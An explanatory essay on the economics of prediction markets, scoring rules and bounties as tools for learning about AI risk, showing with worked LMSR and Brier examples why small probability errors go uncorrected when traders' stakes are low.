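# Why low stakes leave errors uncorrected in market and bounty schemes for AI oversight

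## Proposals to learn about AI risk through markets, bounties and scoring rules

Prediction markets, bounties and scoring rules all pay people for what they know. A prediction market pays traders who take the right side of a question about the future. A bounty pays people who report flaws, and a scoring rule pays forecasters according to the probability they gave and what happened. Researchers, traders and donors have proposed all three as ways to find out how dangerous AI systems are and how they will affect the economy.

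Suppose a market trades on whether an AI system will cause a serious incident by the end of next year. A contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 10 cents, which readers take to mean a 10% chance. A tester who has spent some weeks trying to break one of the leading models has reason to think the chance is 15%. If other traders offer only a hundred contracts before the price reaches 15 cents, her expected profit is less than $5. She may have to wait a year for the result, and she thinks she will probably lose everything she paid. She might buy anyway, but if she decides she has better things to do, the price stays at 10 cents and everyone who looks it up gets an estimate that, if she is right, is five points too low.

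Those five points are the error, meaning the gap between the published figure and the best estimate that informed people could give. Her stakes are the money or other reward she can gain or lose by correcting it. Every such scheme depends on somebody like her taking the trouble to correct errors, so it matters how large an error can go uncorrected when the stakes are this low.

### How contracts, scores and bounties work

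In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A yes contract at 10 cents is worth buying for anyone who thinks the event is more than 10% likely, and a no contract at about 90 cents is worth buying for anyone who thinks it is less likely, so people read the price as a probability. The market ends with a resolution, a ruling on whether the event happened, which decides who gets the dollar. In *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a live Polymarket market about the AI company Anthropic, a yes contract on a value between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and a no contract cost 37.3 cents. Anyone who bought both would pay $1.056 for a certain dollar. The extra 5.6 cents comes from the gap between what buyers bid and what sellers ask, which traders pay when they want to trade immediately.

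The offers come from other traders, who leave standing orders to buy or sell at a stated price. Liquidity is how much a newcomer can buy or sell before the price moves by a given amount. In a thin market, one with few traders or little money on offer, that may be a few dollars' worth.

A scoring rule needs no trading partner. The forecaster states a probability, and once the outcome is known, a formula compares the two and gives a score that determines her pay. The rule is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Our tester, who believes 15%, can expect a score of 0.1275 if she says so and 0.15 if she says 0%. If she skips the work and copies the market's 10%,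 she can expect 0.13, which is barely worse than her score for reporting 15%. A proper rule therefore rewards her honesty, but only slightly when her belief is close to the published number.

A bounty is a posted payment for a report that meets stated criteria. Software companies use them to find security flaws, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, set out the procedure in a 2023 report on extending the idea to AI. The company lists the systems that outsiders may test. A hacker who finds something sends in a description, a judgement of how serious it is and the steps needed to reproduce it; the developers confirm the flaw, and the company pays. In a safety bounty the hunter tries to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model itself, for example instructions for making a virus, and leaves the company's servers alone. Traders and forecasters have to wait for an event before they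 get their money. A bounty hunter doesn't, but somebody has to decide whether the report counts. (There are also market schemes in which a person or an AI model rules on questions that no event will ever settle.)

### What was proposed, and who paid

Different people have the knowledge that these proposals are meant to bring out. Staff at AI companies see test results on models that the public cannot yet use, and they know the release plans. Outside testers know which safeguards fail and how much effort it takes to get past them. Some people with no connection to AI companies, such as an economist who follows bookkeepers' wages or a forecaster with a long record on similar questions, also know part of the answer.

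In one small, early attempt, Ezra Brodey, who had run the markets at a start-up called Insight Prediction, raised $8,000 in April 2023 to subsidise real-money questions on Polymarket, one of the two dominant prediction markets. The subsidy was meant to make accurate information worth supplying. Brodey explained in *Subsidize real money prediction markets on high impact topics*, a funding request on the crowdfunding site Manifund, that his partner Nuño Sempere ran an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone. It was there to be the "dumb money". Better-informed people would profit by trading against it, which would give them a reason to do some research.

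The pilot put about $6,000 into six markets. When Brodey totaled the results, the program had accounted for about $76,000 of trades and lost about $4,400, two-thirds of it on a single question about Ukraine's counter-offensive. Only one market, with a subsidy of $305, concerned AI. Traders bet on whether OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 500 billion parameters. Brodey had also wanted a market on AI regulation, but Polymarket's managers had come to prefer short questions that might go viral, and he had too little money to change their minds. His figures count trades and don't show whether prices became more accurate. While the pilot was still running, he asked for $90,000 to expand it, including $57,000 for subsidies, but he seems not to have received it.

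Another plan was to add to the liquidity rewards that Polymarket already pays to traders who leave standing orders. According to its documentation, *Liquidity Rewards*, Polymarket samples each order book once a minute and shares out a daily pot, with more for larger orders and for orders close to the middle of the market. An active trader on the site noticed that little of this money went to AI markets. Polymarket was spending about $17,000 a day on rewards overall, but $5 a day on the question of whether AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The trader wanted donors to raise rewards to about $30 a day on each of ten AI markets, perhaps starting with $100 a day to attract attention. Six months would cost $55,000.

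The argument for the proposal is that skilled traders ignore an odd price in a thin market, because even a correct hunch would earn them too little to be worth checking. With enough money to trade against, the same hunch justifies an afternoon of research. This seems right as a description of traders, though it comes from someone who stood to gain from the rewards and disclosed that.

It is unclear whether anyone put up the $55,000. At the time, outsiders had no formal way to pay, but now they do. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* gives the example of a sponsor who deposits $1,000 with a limit of $100 a day, which pays for ten days of extra rewards on a chosen market. The feature became known for a market on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027, which a user accidentally sponsored with about $70,000 in February 2026, according to The Defiant's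 *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return*. That is more than the trader had sought for ten AI markets over half a year.

The accident showed that sponsorship brings in orders. Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* (2026), an analysis by a data vendor, tracks the order book before and after the sponsorship began. Earlier that month, there were enough offers to fill a $100,000 purchase of yes contracts only 4% of the time; afterwards there always were. Pushing the price up by one cent cost nearly eight times as much as before. The episode doesn't show whether sponsorship makes prices more accurate, because no new information arrives about the Second Coming and traders had nothing to discover through research.

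*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* makes a much larger request, for AI labs, large technology companies and philanthropists to pay for the liquidity in a set of prediction markets. Some contracts would cover official US employment and wage figures for each occupation one, two and five years ahead, and others would cover future AI capabilities. Economists, AI experts and experienced forecasters disagree widely about what AI will do to growth and jobs, and the essay attributes part of this to pay, because few people have a strong financial reason to work out which occupations will shrink, and when. Unlike in a survey, experts would have to forecast in detail and risk their own capital. An employee of Metaculus, a forecasting website without trading, replied under the essay that some of this pay already exists. The Metaculus tournament on automation and jobs offers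 $30,000 for accuracy and $5,000 for good comments.

The essay acknowledges that nobody knows how large the sponsorship would have to be. Two economists, Andrey Fradkin of Boston University and Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, are seeking $250,000 to study the question. Their request on Manifund, *Well-capitalized prediction markets for measuring AI's economic impacts*, would pay for four months of work on contract design, law and the subsidy required, but not for the subsidy itself. They guess that the full scheme would cost around $10 million. In August 2026, the request showed no money raised. One of the risks they list is that too few people will take part even with the incentives.

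Other advocates want markets mainly to reveal what is happening inside AI labs. Employees who know that a model is behaving badly could trade on that knowledge, and the public would see the price move without anyone leaking a document. Something similar happened in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, was preparing a short public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. People who knew about the statement traded on that knowledge before it came out. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes this, partly from conversations with those traders. Manifold uses play money, so financial gain can hardly have been their motive. Supporters of the idea also worry that some information is dangerous to release, that staff may behave differently if they expect every decision to affect a price, and that the profits would go to people inside the labs.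 Fradkin and Karger are considering the opposite policy, barring employees of leading AI companies from their markets. This would protect other traders from losing to insiders, but it would also exclude the people who know most.

Bounties have more of a track record, and an early result was discouraging. In 2022 OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on problematic outputs from ChatGPT. It drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 each in credits for OpenAI's own services, or less than $7 per entry. Rethink Priorities reports one researcher's view that OpenAI's staff learned nothing valuable from the entries, although the contest produced further examples of familiar problems. The researcher mostly blamed the design, and would in future ask each entrant for a set of examples that point to one underlying fault. The small prizes may also have contributed, but a single contest is not enough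 to separate the two causes.

Rethink Priorities still thought bounties were worth trying, and put the cost of a trial at $50,000 to $500,000. It favoured a scheme in which an independent body defines dangerous capabilities and pays up to $1 million to anyone who can show that a public model has one. It also thought there was room for open contests judged by a panel, with prizes of up to $10,000, and for invitation-only schemes that pay trusted bounty hunters up to $100,000 for flaws in private systems. In all of these, hunters do the work first and get nothing if someone else reports the flaw sooner or the judges are unimpressed. The company may also keep the information to itself. If it makes secrecy a condition of payment, it is paying people to keep quiet about flaws they might otherwise have published. Bounties have since become established in the AI industry, and several companies run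 their own.

### Why a wrong price should correct itself

The market proposals rely on an argument that economists also make about stock prices, which is that traders can profit by correcting a wrong price. Suppose a forecaster with an excellent public record gives an event a 90% chance, while a contract that pays $1 if the event happens sells for 30 cents. Anyone can then buy for 30 cents something worth about 90. Each purchase pushes the price up, and buying stays profitable until the price is near 90 cents. If a market were regularly less accurate than the best available expert, traders could therefore profit by following the expert, and they would do so until the market was no longer worse. The same reasoning applies to bias and manipulation, because if partisans push a price away from the truth, others can profit by pushing it back.

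Traders sometimes correct a wrong price even when the profit is trivial. One blogger spent $200 of play money on Manifold to move an absurd question, whether the site's founder would face a felony charge, from 5% to 95%. Other traders returned it to 5% within the hour.

But the short version of this argument shows only that a wrong price offers a profit. For traders to correct the price, that profit must also outweigh the research, the fees, having money locked up until the resolution, and the risk that the platform fails or rules the wrong way. The more careful advocates acknowledge this. One of them noticed that traders on Futuur, a small cryptocurrency site, put only 75% on humans not reaching Mars by 2024, though he was practically certain that they would not. The market held about $100, and neither he nor anyone else corrected the price, since he stood to make only around $33 after a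 year and would first have had to obtain the right cryptocurrency and get around the site's ban on Americans.

Large markets can have the same problem. An earlier Polymarket question asked whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and the price settled at 3%. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year? (2025)* calculated that a sceptic could win more than $13,000 there, but only by locking up over $1 million for most of a year, for a return of about 1%. *Building the truth machine* found that on political questions there is usually nobody to trade with, so an informed person has no way to make a profit. Its example is a Polymarket contract on a possible millionaires' tax, which had less than $50,000 of total trading and almost no liquidity.

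These points limit the self-correction argument to errors big enough, in markets deep enough, for someone to profit by correcting them. A reader of the price usually can't tell whether a given market meets those conditions. A price that has not moved for a month may mean that every informed person agrees with it, or that no informed person has looked. In October 2026 Polymarket traders put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing its AI training by the end of the month, about as direct a question on AI oversight as any market has carried. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) presented the figure to investors as too high to ignore, since people had real money at risk, but did not give the amount.

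### Private stakes and social importance

Suppose the incident in the tester's market would do $1 billion of damage. The difference between 10% and 15% is then $50 million in expected harm, and a regulator or an insurer might well act differently on the higher number. But the tester gets only the few dollars on offer, plus whatever satisfaction or reputation comes from having been right, and once she has traded, everyone else can see the better price for free. A question can therefore matter enormously without anyone being paid enough to make sure its price is right.

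In Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company reviewed the markets on Polymarket and its main rival, Kalshi. About 90% of Kalshi's trading is on sports, and over 80% of Polymarket's is on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. He found dozens of markets on AI, with $25 million traded, but most ask which lab will have the top model on a given date, and he judged the questions too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. Scott Alexander, a blogger who once predicted that strong markets on world events would revolutionise society, wrote in January 2026 that such markets now exist but that he doesn't "feel revolutionized".

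Public health offers a closer parallel to AI risk. After its launch in 2021, Kalshi ran weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, close to what experts had been asking for. The questions attracted about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave German cases a 3% chance of passing a certain level by late December, and they passed it. One such miss proves little, since events with a 3% chance should sometimes happen, but Asterisk counted several large misses in the series and found no hospital system or health agency that had adopted the forecasts.

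Important risks do sometimes attract money when they are also in the news. Kalshi and Polymarket have carried thousands of markets on risks such as wars and bank failures, with a median trading volume of $82,000. But traders tend to arrive after a story has become big, so the Asterisk analysis credits these markets with monitoring known risks, not with detecting new ones. A flaw that only a few testers have found in an unreleased model has not made the news, so it is unlikely to attract traders.

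All of the proposals rely on somebody who cares about the answer to make up for low stakes by paying the people who might know it. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* names the AI labs as natural sponsors, because they have the budgets and the strongest reason to want the information. That may be true for forecasts of employment, but a lab that sponsored forecasts of whether its own model will cause a disaster would be paying strangers to publish bad news about it.

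## What a trader earns by correcting a wrong price

The tester who put the chance of an incident at 15% could expect to earn less than $5 because other traders had offered only a hundred contracts below that price. An automated market maker removes this limit because it is a program that never runs out of contracts. It also sets its prices by a formula, which makes her profit easy to calculate.

Subsidised prediction markets usually use the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a formula devised by the economist Robin Hanson. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) calls it the de facto standard for these markets.

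### What the LMSR pays

The program keeps count of the yes contracts it has sold, less any it has bought back. If that number is q, the price of the next contract is

e^(q/b) / (1 + e^(q/b))

where b is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses at the start. With a larger b, traders have to buy more contracts to move the price, and the sponsor can lose more.

The price climbs a little with every contract the tester buys, so her total cost is the sum of all the prices along the way. To move the price from p to r, she pays b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose b is $1,000 and she moves the price from 10% to 15%. She pays $57.16 and gets about 462.6 contracts. If the incident happens, they pay $462.62 and she is $405.46 ahead. If it doesn't, she has lost her $57.16. In general, her profit is

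b × ln(r/p) if the event happens, and

b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it does not.

Chen and Pennock (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, derive the same payments by treating the market as a scoring rule that traders share. Whoever changes the probability receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of r scores b × ln(r) if the event happens, and subtracting the old probability's score, b × ln(p), gives the profit above. A trader therefore earns money only for improving on the previous price, however much she knows about the question.

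To find what she can expect, weight the two results by her own probabilities. If she believes r, her expected profit is

b × [r × ln(r/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

The tester's expected profit is 15% of $405.46 minus 85% of $57.16, or about $12. Buying more would reduce it, because she would be paying over 15 cents for contracts that she thinks are worth 15. Here are her expected profits for several other estimates, again with b at $1,000 and a starting price of 10%.

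| Her estimate | Profit if it happens | Loss if it does not | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | $223 | $28 | $3 |
| 15% | $405 | $57 | $12 |
| 20% | $693 | $118 | $44 |
| 30% | $1,099 | $251 | $154 |
| 50% | $1,609 | $588 | $511 |

An error of 40 points is eight times as large as an error of five, but correcting it earns about 42 times as much.

### Why the reward shrinks with the square of the error

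A small error is unprofitable for two reasons at once. The tester makes little on each contract, and she can buy only a few before the price reaches her estimate. Call the error e. Near a price of p, it takes about b × e/(p(1 − p)) contracts to close the gap. The earliest ones cost e less than she thinks they are worth and the last ones cost almost exactly what she thinks they are worth, so her average profit per contract is about e/2. Multiplying the two gives an expected profit of roughly

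b × e² / (2p(1 − p)).

Halving the error therefore cuts the reward to about a quarter. For the move from 10% to 15%, this approximation gives $13.89, a little above the exact $12.24, and it becomes more accurate as the error gets smaller.

The Brier score also gives little reward for correcting a small error. By reporting her 15% instead of copying the market's 10%, the tester could expect to improve her score by only 0.0025, which is 0.05 squared. If a sponsor paid $1,000 for each full point of improvement, finding the five-point error would be worth $2.50 and finding a 40-point error would be worth $160. The Brier reward depends only on the size of the error, while the LMSR pays more for the same error when the price is close to 0 or 100%. Under the LMSR, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 55% can expect about $5, less than half of what the tester can expect for moving it from 10%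 to 15%.

### Errors that a $200 cost leaves in place

Now suppose that trading costs the tester $200, counting her time, the research and the trouble of getting money onto the platform. She would not trade for an expected profit of $12. Even if her estimate were 30%, her expected profit would be only $154, so she would leave the price at 10%. Her expected profit passes $200 only when her estimate passes about 33%.

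A trader who thinks the price is too high cannot earn enough to justify correcting it. Even if she is certain that the incident will not happen, she can make at most $105 by selling the price down towards zero. Informed people could therefore believe that the probability is anywhere from 0 to 33% and still leave the price in this market at 10%.

The no-trade region is the range of prices around a trader's estimate within which trading does not pay. With a $200 cost, a tester who believes 15% would leave alone any price from roughly 2% to 45%. Lowering the cost narrows this region slowly, because profit grows roughly with the square of the correction. If the cost fell by three-quarters, to $50, a trader whose estimate was anywhere from 10% to about 21% would still leave a 10% price alone. A sponsor could instead raise b, but it would have to be more than $16,000 before the tester's five-point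 correction covered the $200 cost.

Her decision also depends on whether she has to spend the $200 before she knows what her estimate will be. If she has already done the testing as part of her job, the research costs her nothing more and only the trouble of trading counts. If she would have to do the testing just for this trade, she has to guess beforehand what she might find.

Suppose the trader agrees with the market's 10% estimate before running a week of tests. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the tests will raise her estimate to 50%, and that otherwise they will rule the incident out. She would make $511 by trading in the first case and $105 in the second, or about $186 on average. She would lose money by running the tests, although everyone would learn a great deal from them. Even if a test revealed the outcome with certainty, she would make only $325 on average by trading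 on it.

### Order books, fees and spreads

On an exchange such as Polymarket, the tester's profit depends on how many standing orders there are, so when there are few, even a very large error may not be worth anyone's time to correct. Suppose other traders offer 40 contracts at 11 cents, 30 at 12 cents and 30 at 14 cents, and nothing more until 60 cents. If she thinks the probability is 15%, she can buy all 100 and expect to make $2.80. If she thinks it is 50%, she can expect to make $37.80 from the same contracts, but she has to stop there because the next one costs 60 cents. The LMSR would have kept selling to her, raising her expected profit to $511.

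She could post an order to buy at 45 cents and hope somebody sells to her. This would change what other people see on the screen, but Chen and Pennock point out that traders have good reason not to post orders in a thin market. A trader who posts one shows everyone what she thinks, and she earns nothing if nobody takes the other side.

The gap between the buying and selling prices creates a no-trade region by itself. In the Polymarket contract on Anthropic's valuation, buying yes made sense only for someone who put the chance above 68.3%, and buying no, at 37.3 cents, only for someone who put it below 62.7%. Anyone in between had no profitable trade at those prices, even if research and time cost nothing. An exchange fee of one cent per contract would widen the region to between 61.7% and 69.3%.

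More money in the market makes it easier to cover a fixed cost like the tester's $200, because she can spread it over more contracts. It doesn't help with a fee she pays on each contract. If a contract is worth 15 cents to her and costs 14.5 cents plus a one-cent fee, she loses half a cent on every contract, however many she buys. Even when the price is low enough for her to trade, the one-cent fee makes her stop buying at 14 cents, which leaves the last cent of the error uncorrected.

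An LMSR has no gap between its buying and selling prices for a tiny order, but the gap grows with the size of the order. By the formula that Brahma and colleagues give, a trader who buys a hundred contracts at a price of 50%, with b at $1,000, pays an average of 2.5 cents more per contract than she would get for selling a hundred. The profits in the table already account for this gap.

### Caution, small budgets and waiting

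So far the tester has cared only about her average profit, but most people also dislike the chance of losing. In Chen and Pennock's framework, this dislike makes a trader stop buying before the price reaches her estimate. Each contract she buys makes her richer if the incident happens and poorer if it doesn't, so an extra dollar becomes worth less to her when the contract pays than when it doesn't.

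Suppose a trader believes the probability is 50%, has $1,000 in total and values every doubling of her money equally, which is a common way to model caution. If the market starts at 10% and b is $1,000, she stops buying at about 28%. If she had $10,000, she would keep buying until about 45%. People who look up the price after she stops at 28% can't tell that she believes 50%.

This model may overstate the problem for small bets. Grimm and Engelmann (2004), in *Overbidding in First Price Private Value Auctions Revisited*, cite Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler's argument that someone who considers her whole wealth should hardly care about risk over small sums. The tester probably has savings, so a possible loss of $57 should not frighten her. A possible loss of $588, the cost of pushing the price from 10% to 50%, is more likely to.

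Even a trader who doesn't mind risk may run out of cash. With $100 she can move the price from 10% to at most about 18.6%, whatever she believes. If she believes 50%, her expected profit is $259, about half of what she would expect to make by moving the price all the way to 50%. Other people who share her view can continue the correction, but each has a smaller error to correct and a smaller reward than the last.

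A trader who knows that a price is wrong can sometimes earn more by waiting to correct it. In *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, Ban (2018) gives an example in which an expert gets a clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, the public gets one on Monday, and the answer comes out on Wednesday. Every clue misses the answer by the same amount and is equally likely to be too high or too low, so anyone who has seen one that is too high and one that is too low can work out the answer exactly. If the expert reveals her clue by trading on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that the whole market will know the answer on Monday. If she waits, the price stays wrong for two days, but there is a 75% chance that she will be able to announce the answer herself on Tuesday and collect the reward.

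### The flat maximum

A trader who believes the probability is 50% but gets bored and stops trading when the price reaches 45% gives up only $5 of her $511 expected profit. Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago, when they began paying experimental subjects for good answers. They called it a flat maximum, because the curve of expected pay against a subject's answer was nearly level around its highest point. A subject could miss the best answer by a wide margin and lose little pay.

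*Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) describes a task in which a subject says which of two objects is brighter, and gets a cent if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. She does best by naming the first object whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be the brighter one. But if all degrees of confidence are equally common, she could set her cutoff anywhere between 25% and 75% and lose no more than about 8% of her expected pay. If she picked a new cutoff at random each time, she would lose no more than 12%.

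They concluded that the maxima of proper scoring rules are "inevitably quite flat", and their main advice was to pay more. Multiplying every payment by ten also multiplies the dollars that a careless subject loses by ten, though the percentage stays the same. For probability estimates, they saw little else that an experimenter could do. They also admitted that they had no string of experiments showing that flat rewards make people careless, because few researchers had designed experiments that could test this.

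Economists later debated this at length in the context of auctions. In a first-price auction, everyone submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. If four people bid for something that each values at a random amount up to $10, and they care only about average profit, theory predicts that each will bid three-quarters of her value. In laboratory experiments, people usually bid more. James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker had explained this mainly by risk aversion, since a higher bid gives a smaller but more likely profit.

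Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected to testing the theory by how far subjects' bids were from its predictions. He thought it more natural to ask how much money the subjects had lost by their bids, and he found the losses too small to reject the theory. For example, if a bidder with a value of $8 bids $6.40 instead of her best bid of $6, her expected profit falls from $1.02 to 99 cents.

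Daniel Friedman's reply, summarised by Grimm and Engelmann, was perhaps the most damaging of several that appeared in 1992. The bidder in the example would also lose about three cents by bidding 40 cents too little. If people made mistakes only because mistakes cost them little, they should have bid too low about as often as too high, but they mostly bid too high.

Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in a comment also titled *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, disputed that the losses were small. Harrison had looked at median bids, which rarely win, so changing them makes little difference to expected profit. In one series of their experiments, subjects earned an average of $22.48 but would have earned $48.42 by bidding as the theory predicts. They had also tried tripling the payoffs, which had no significant effect on the bids. In later experiments they paid up to 20 times as much,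 and if anything the bids moved slightly further from the prediction.

Cox and colleagues accepted that stakes affect behaviour. They had seen a minority of subjects stop taking the auction seriously when they drew a low value and had little chance of winning. These subjects bid close to zero, or occasionally more than the item was worth to them. Cox and colleagues also noted that a person who cared only about money would choose the best bid even if it earned her only slightly more than other bids. The small difference can matter only if she also cares about something else, such as the effort of working out the best bid. For the same reason, $12 would be enough to make the tester trade if she really gave up nothing by trading.

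According to Neugebauer and Selten (2002), in *Individual Behavior of First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, even Harrison came to accept that the money bidders lost was no more important a measure than the bids themselves. Their own experiment suggested another reason for the high bids: people who see the best rival bid only after losing learn that they should have bid more, but not how much less would have been enough when they won. In the experiment, 174 people each bid in 100 auctions against a computer. When subjects saw the best rival bid only after losing, as in most earlier experiments, 75% of them bid too high on average, compared with 48% when they always saw it and 41% when they never did.

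These results suggest that low stakes do not by themselves bias people's answers. Something else, such as misleading feedback, has to introduce the bias, and low stakes then give people little reason to correct it. The auctions are only a partial guide to markets, because a bidder cannot profit from rivals who bid too high. A trader can profit when other people pay too much for a contract, if the error is large enough to be worth trading on.

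### When a few points of probability decide something

Uncorrected mistakes near the best answer may seem not to matter if they barely reduce the payoff. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards found this consoling, at least outside their own field. They suggested that the world works as well as it does because even serious stupidity usually does little harm. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that the effect can be useful, since people can choose a cheap, simple forecasting model and lose very little accuracy.

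Whether this applies to a wrong price depends on how people use that price. Suppose a regulator can delay the release of an AI model at a cost of $120 million, and the delay would prevent an incident that would do $1 billion of damage. Delay is worth it if the chance of the incident is above 12%. The market price implies a 10% chance, so the regulator allows the release. If the tester is right that the chance is 15%, the expected damage is $150 million. The regulator's mistake then costs $30 million in expectation, while the tester would have earned $12 for correcting the price and preventing it.

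If the delay cost $400 million, the regulator would order it only at a probability above 40%, so it would let the release go ahead at either figure and the error would do no harm. If the delay cost $149 million, the error would lead the regulator to make the wrong choice, but the loss would be only $1 million. A small error is expensive when the wrong and correct figures are on opposite sides of the point at which someone would change her decision, and the correct figure is well past that point.

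Nobody designing a market knows all of these thresholds in advance, so the average loss from an error matters too. If the threshold at which the regulator would act is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the average loss is half the square of the error times the damage at stake. The trader's reward also varies with the square of the error, and the objection is right to that extent, since halving the error cuts both to a quarter. But the regulator's loss is a fraction of $1 billion, while the trader's reward is a fraction of b. For the tester's five-point error, the average loss is $1.25 million.

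A regulator who knows her threshold for acting can check whether the market is useful to her. With a $200 cost and b at $1,000, a price of 10% does not rule out an informed estimate of 30%, so she learns very little from it if she would act at 12%. She can trust the price more if she would act only above 40%, provided that somebody well informed has been watching it.

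## What it costs to become informed and to trade

Two hours of work can account for the $200 cost that stopped the tester from trading. Suppose she earns $100 an hour testing models for companies. She spends an hour and a half checking how the market defines a serious incident and whether recent news has already changed the odds, then another half hour opening an account and moving money into it. At her usual rate, that time is worth $200, not counting the weeks of testing behind her estimate, which she did for other reasons. Her entry threshold, the expected gain below which she doesn't trade, is therefore $200.

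Some of these costs are smaller per market for people who trade often. A professional who trades in a hundred markets opens an account once, so that half-hour adds 50 cents to the cost of each. The tester may want to trade on only one question. She also has to notice that the market exists and find out whether the law and her employer's rules let her trade. If she needs a lawyer for that, the lawyer's fee could exceed all her other costs.

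### When someone else may get there first

She earns nothing for her two hours if another trader corrects the price while she is reading the rules. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of that, she needs an expected gain of $400 to justify spending $200, because she will collect it only half the time. With b at $1,000 and a price of 10%, her estimate would have to be above about 45%, up from 33% without that risk.

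Rivals can also deter each other from running tests. The week of tests that might raise a trader's estimate to 50% is worth about $186 on average to the first person who trades on the results, and nothing to anyone later. If the tests cost $120, a tester who is sure that nobody else is working on the question can expect to make $66. If she expects a rival who is equally likely to finish first, she can expect only $93 from trading, for an average loss of $27. Her rival faces the same expected loss, so both may decide not to investigate a question that either could have answered at a profit without the other.

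Each tester would start if she knew the other had given up. When testers can't see each other's plans, the stable outcome is that each starts with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between starting and not starting. With two testers, each starts about 71% of the time, and there is an 8% chance that neither does. With ten, each starts about 10% of the time, and there is a 34% chance that nobody does. In this example, adding eight people who could correct the price makes it less likely that anyone will.

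People who only want to know the answer, such as regulators or insurers, would rather somebody else paid for the tests. Economists call this free-riding.

### Why prices cannot reveal everything

Traders can also free-ride, which limits how accurate a price can be. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, imagine traders who choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Part of the risky asset's return is luck, and traders can learn the rest before trading by paying a cost c. Those who don't pay see only the price, but they understand how prices and returns are usually related. The asset's supply also varies at random, which is the noise in the model. Uninformed traders can't see this variation, so when the price is high, they can't tell whether informed traders have good news or the asset is scarce.

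Traders keep paying for information until it leaves them no better off than those who don't pay. Each additional informed trader brings the price closer to what informed people know, so the others learn more for free. Without noise, the price would reveal everything informed traders know, and any one of them could save the cost of the information by reading it from the price. But if they all stopped paying, the price would contain no information and it would be worth paying again, so there would be no stable outcome. As long as information costs something, prices can't reveal all of it, or nobody would have a reason to gather it.

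In the version that Grossman and Stiglitz solve, the share of the knowable variance that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where a measures how much traders dislike risk and n is the knowable variance divided by the variance due to luck. If a × c is 0.1 and n is 1, the price misses about 22% of the knowable variance. Halving the cost reduces this to about 11%. Variance is a squared quantity, though, so the typical error shrinks by only about 30%.

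The amount of noise does not appear in this formula. More noise makes it harder to infer information from the price, which raises the reward for being informed, and just enough extra traders pay for information to cancel the effect. When there is very little noise, hardly anyone pays for information and there is little trade. There is also little trade when information is very cheap, because almost everybody then knows the same thing. Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results only for one attitude to risk and for normally distributed uncertainty, but their argument against fully revealing prices is more general.

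### Why an offer to trade is suspicious

Even people who get their information for free may be unable to profit from it. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved this under four conditions:

- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- The traders have already made every trade that would help them for other reasons, such as insurance.
- They agree on what each piece of evidence would mean, although they may have started with different opinions.
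- It is common knowledge that everyone accepts the proposed trade: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Under these conditions, private information cannot lead to a trade that anyone expects to gain from. Nobody needs insurance, so a person would want to trade only if she thought she had the better side of a bet, but her partner's willingness to take the other side is evidence that she doesn't.

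In their example, with names added, Ann bets Bob a dollar that an event will happen. One of five clues turns up, but Ann and Bob can each only partly read it.

| Clue | How often it turns up | Chance of the event | What Ann sees | What Bob sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
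| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the clue is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes the event two-thirds likely, so she likes her side of the bet. Bob knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes the event only one-third likely, so he likes his side too. If neither reasons any further, they bet.

Ann and Bob can also reason about each other's choices. Bob would refuse if he saw clue 1, because Ann would probably win. So if Ann sees "1 or 2" and Bob accepts, the clue must be 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. She should also refuse if she sees 5. Therefore, if Bob sees "4 or 5" and Ann accepts, the clue must be 4, which is bad for him, and he should refuse too. Both would accept only on clue 3, which makes the event exactly 50% likely. Neither can then expect to gain, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline.

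Milgrom and Stokey show that prices can adjust to reflect everyone's information without any trade, so the theorem doesn't imply that the price is wrong. But if nobody can profit from information, nobody will spend weeks testing a model to get it.

People do trade, so at least one of the conditions must often fail. Some bet for fun, some overrate their own judgement, and some disagree about what the evidence means. A sponsor who pays for an automated market maker is also an exception, because she accepts bets she expects to lose.

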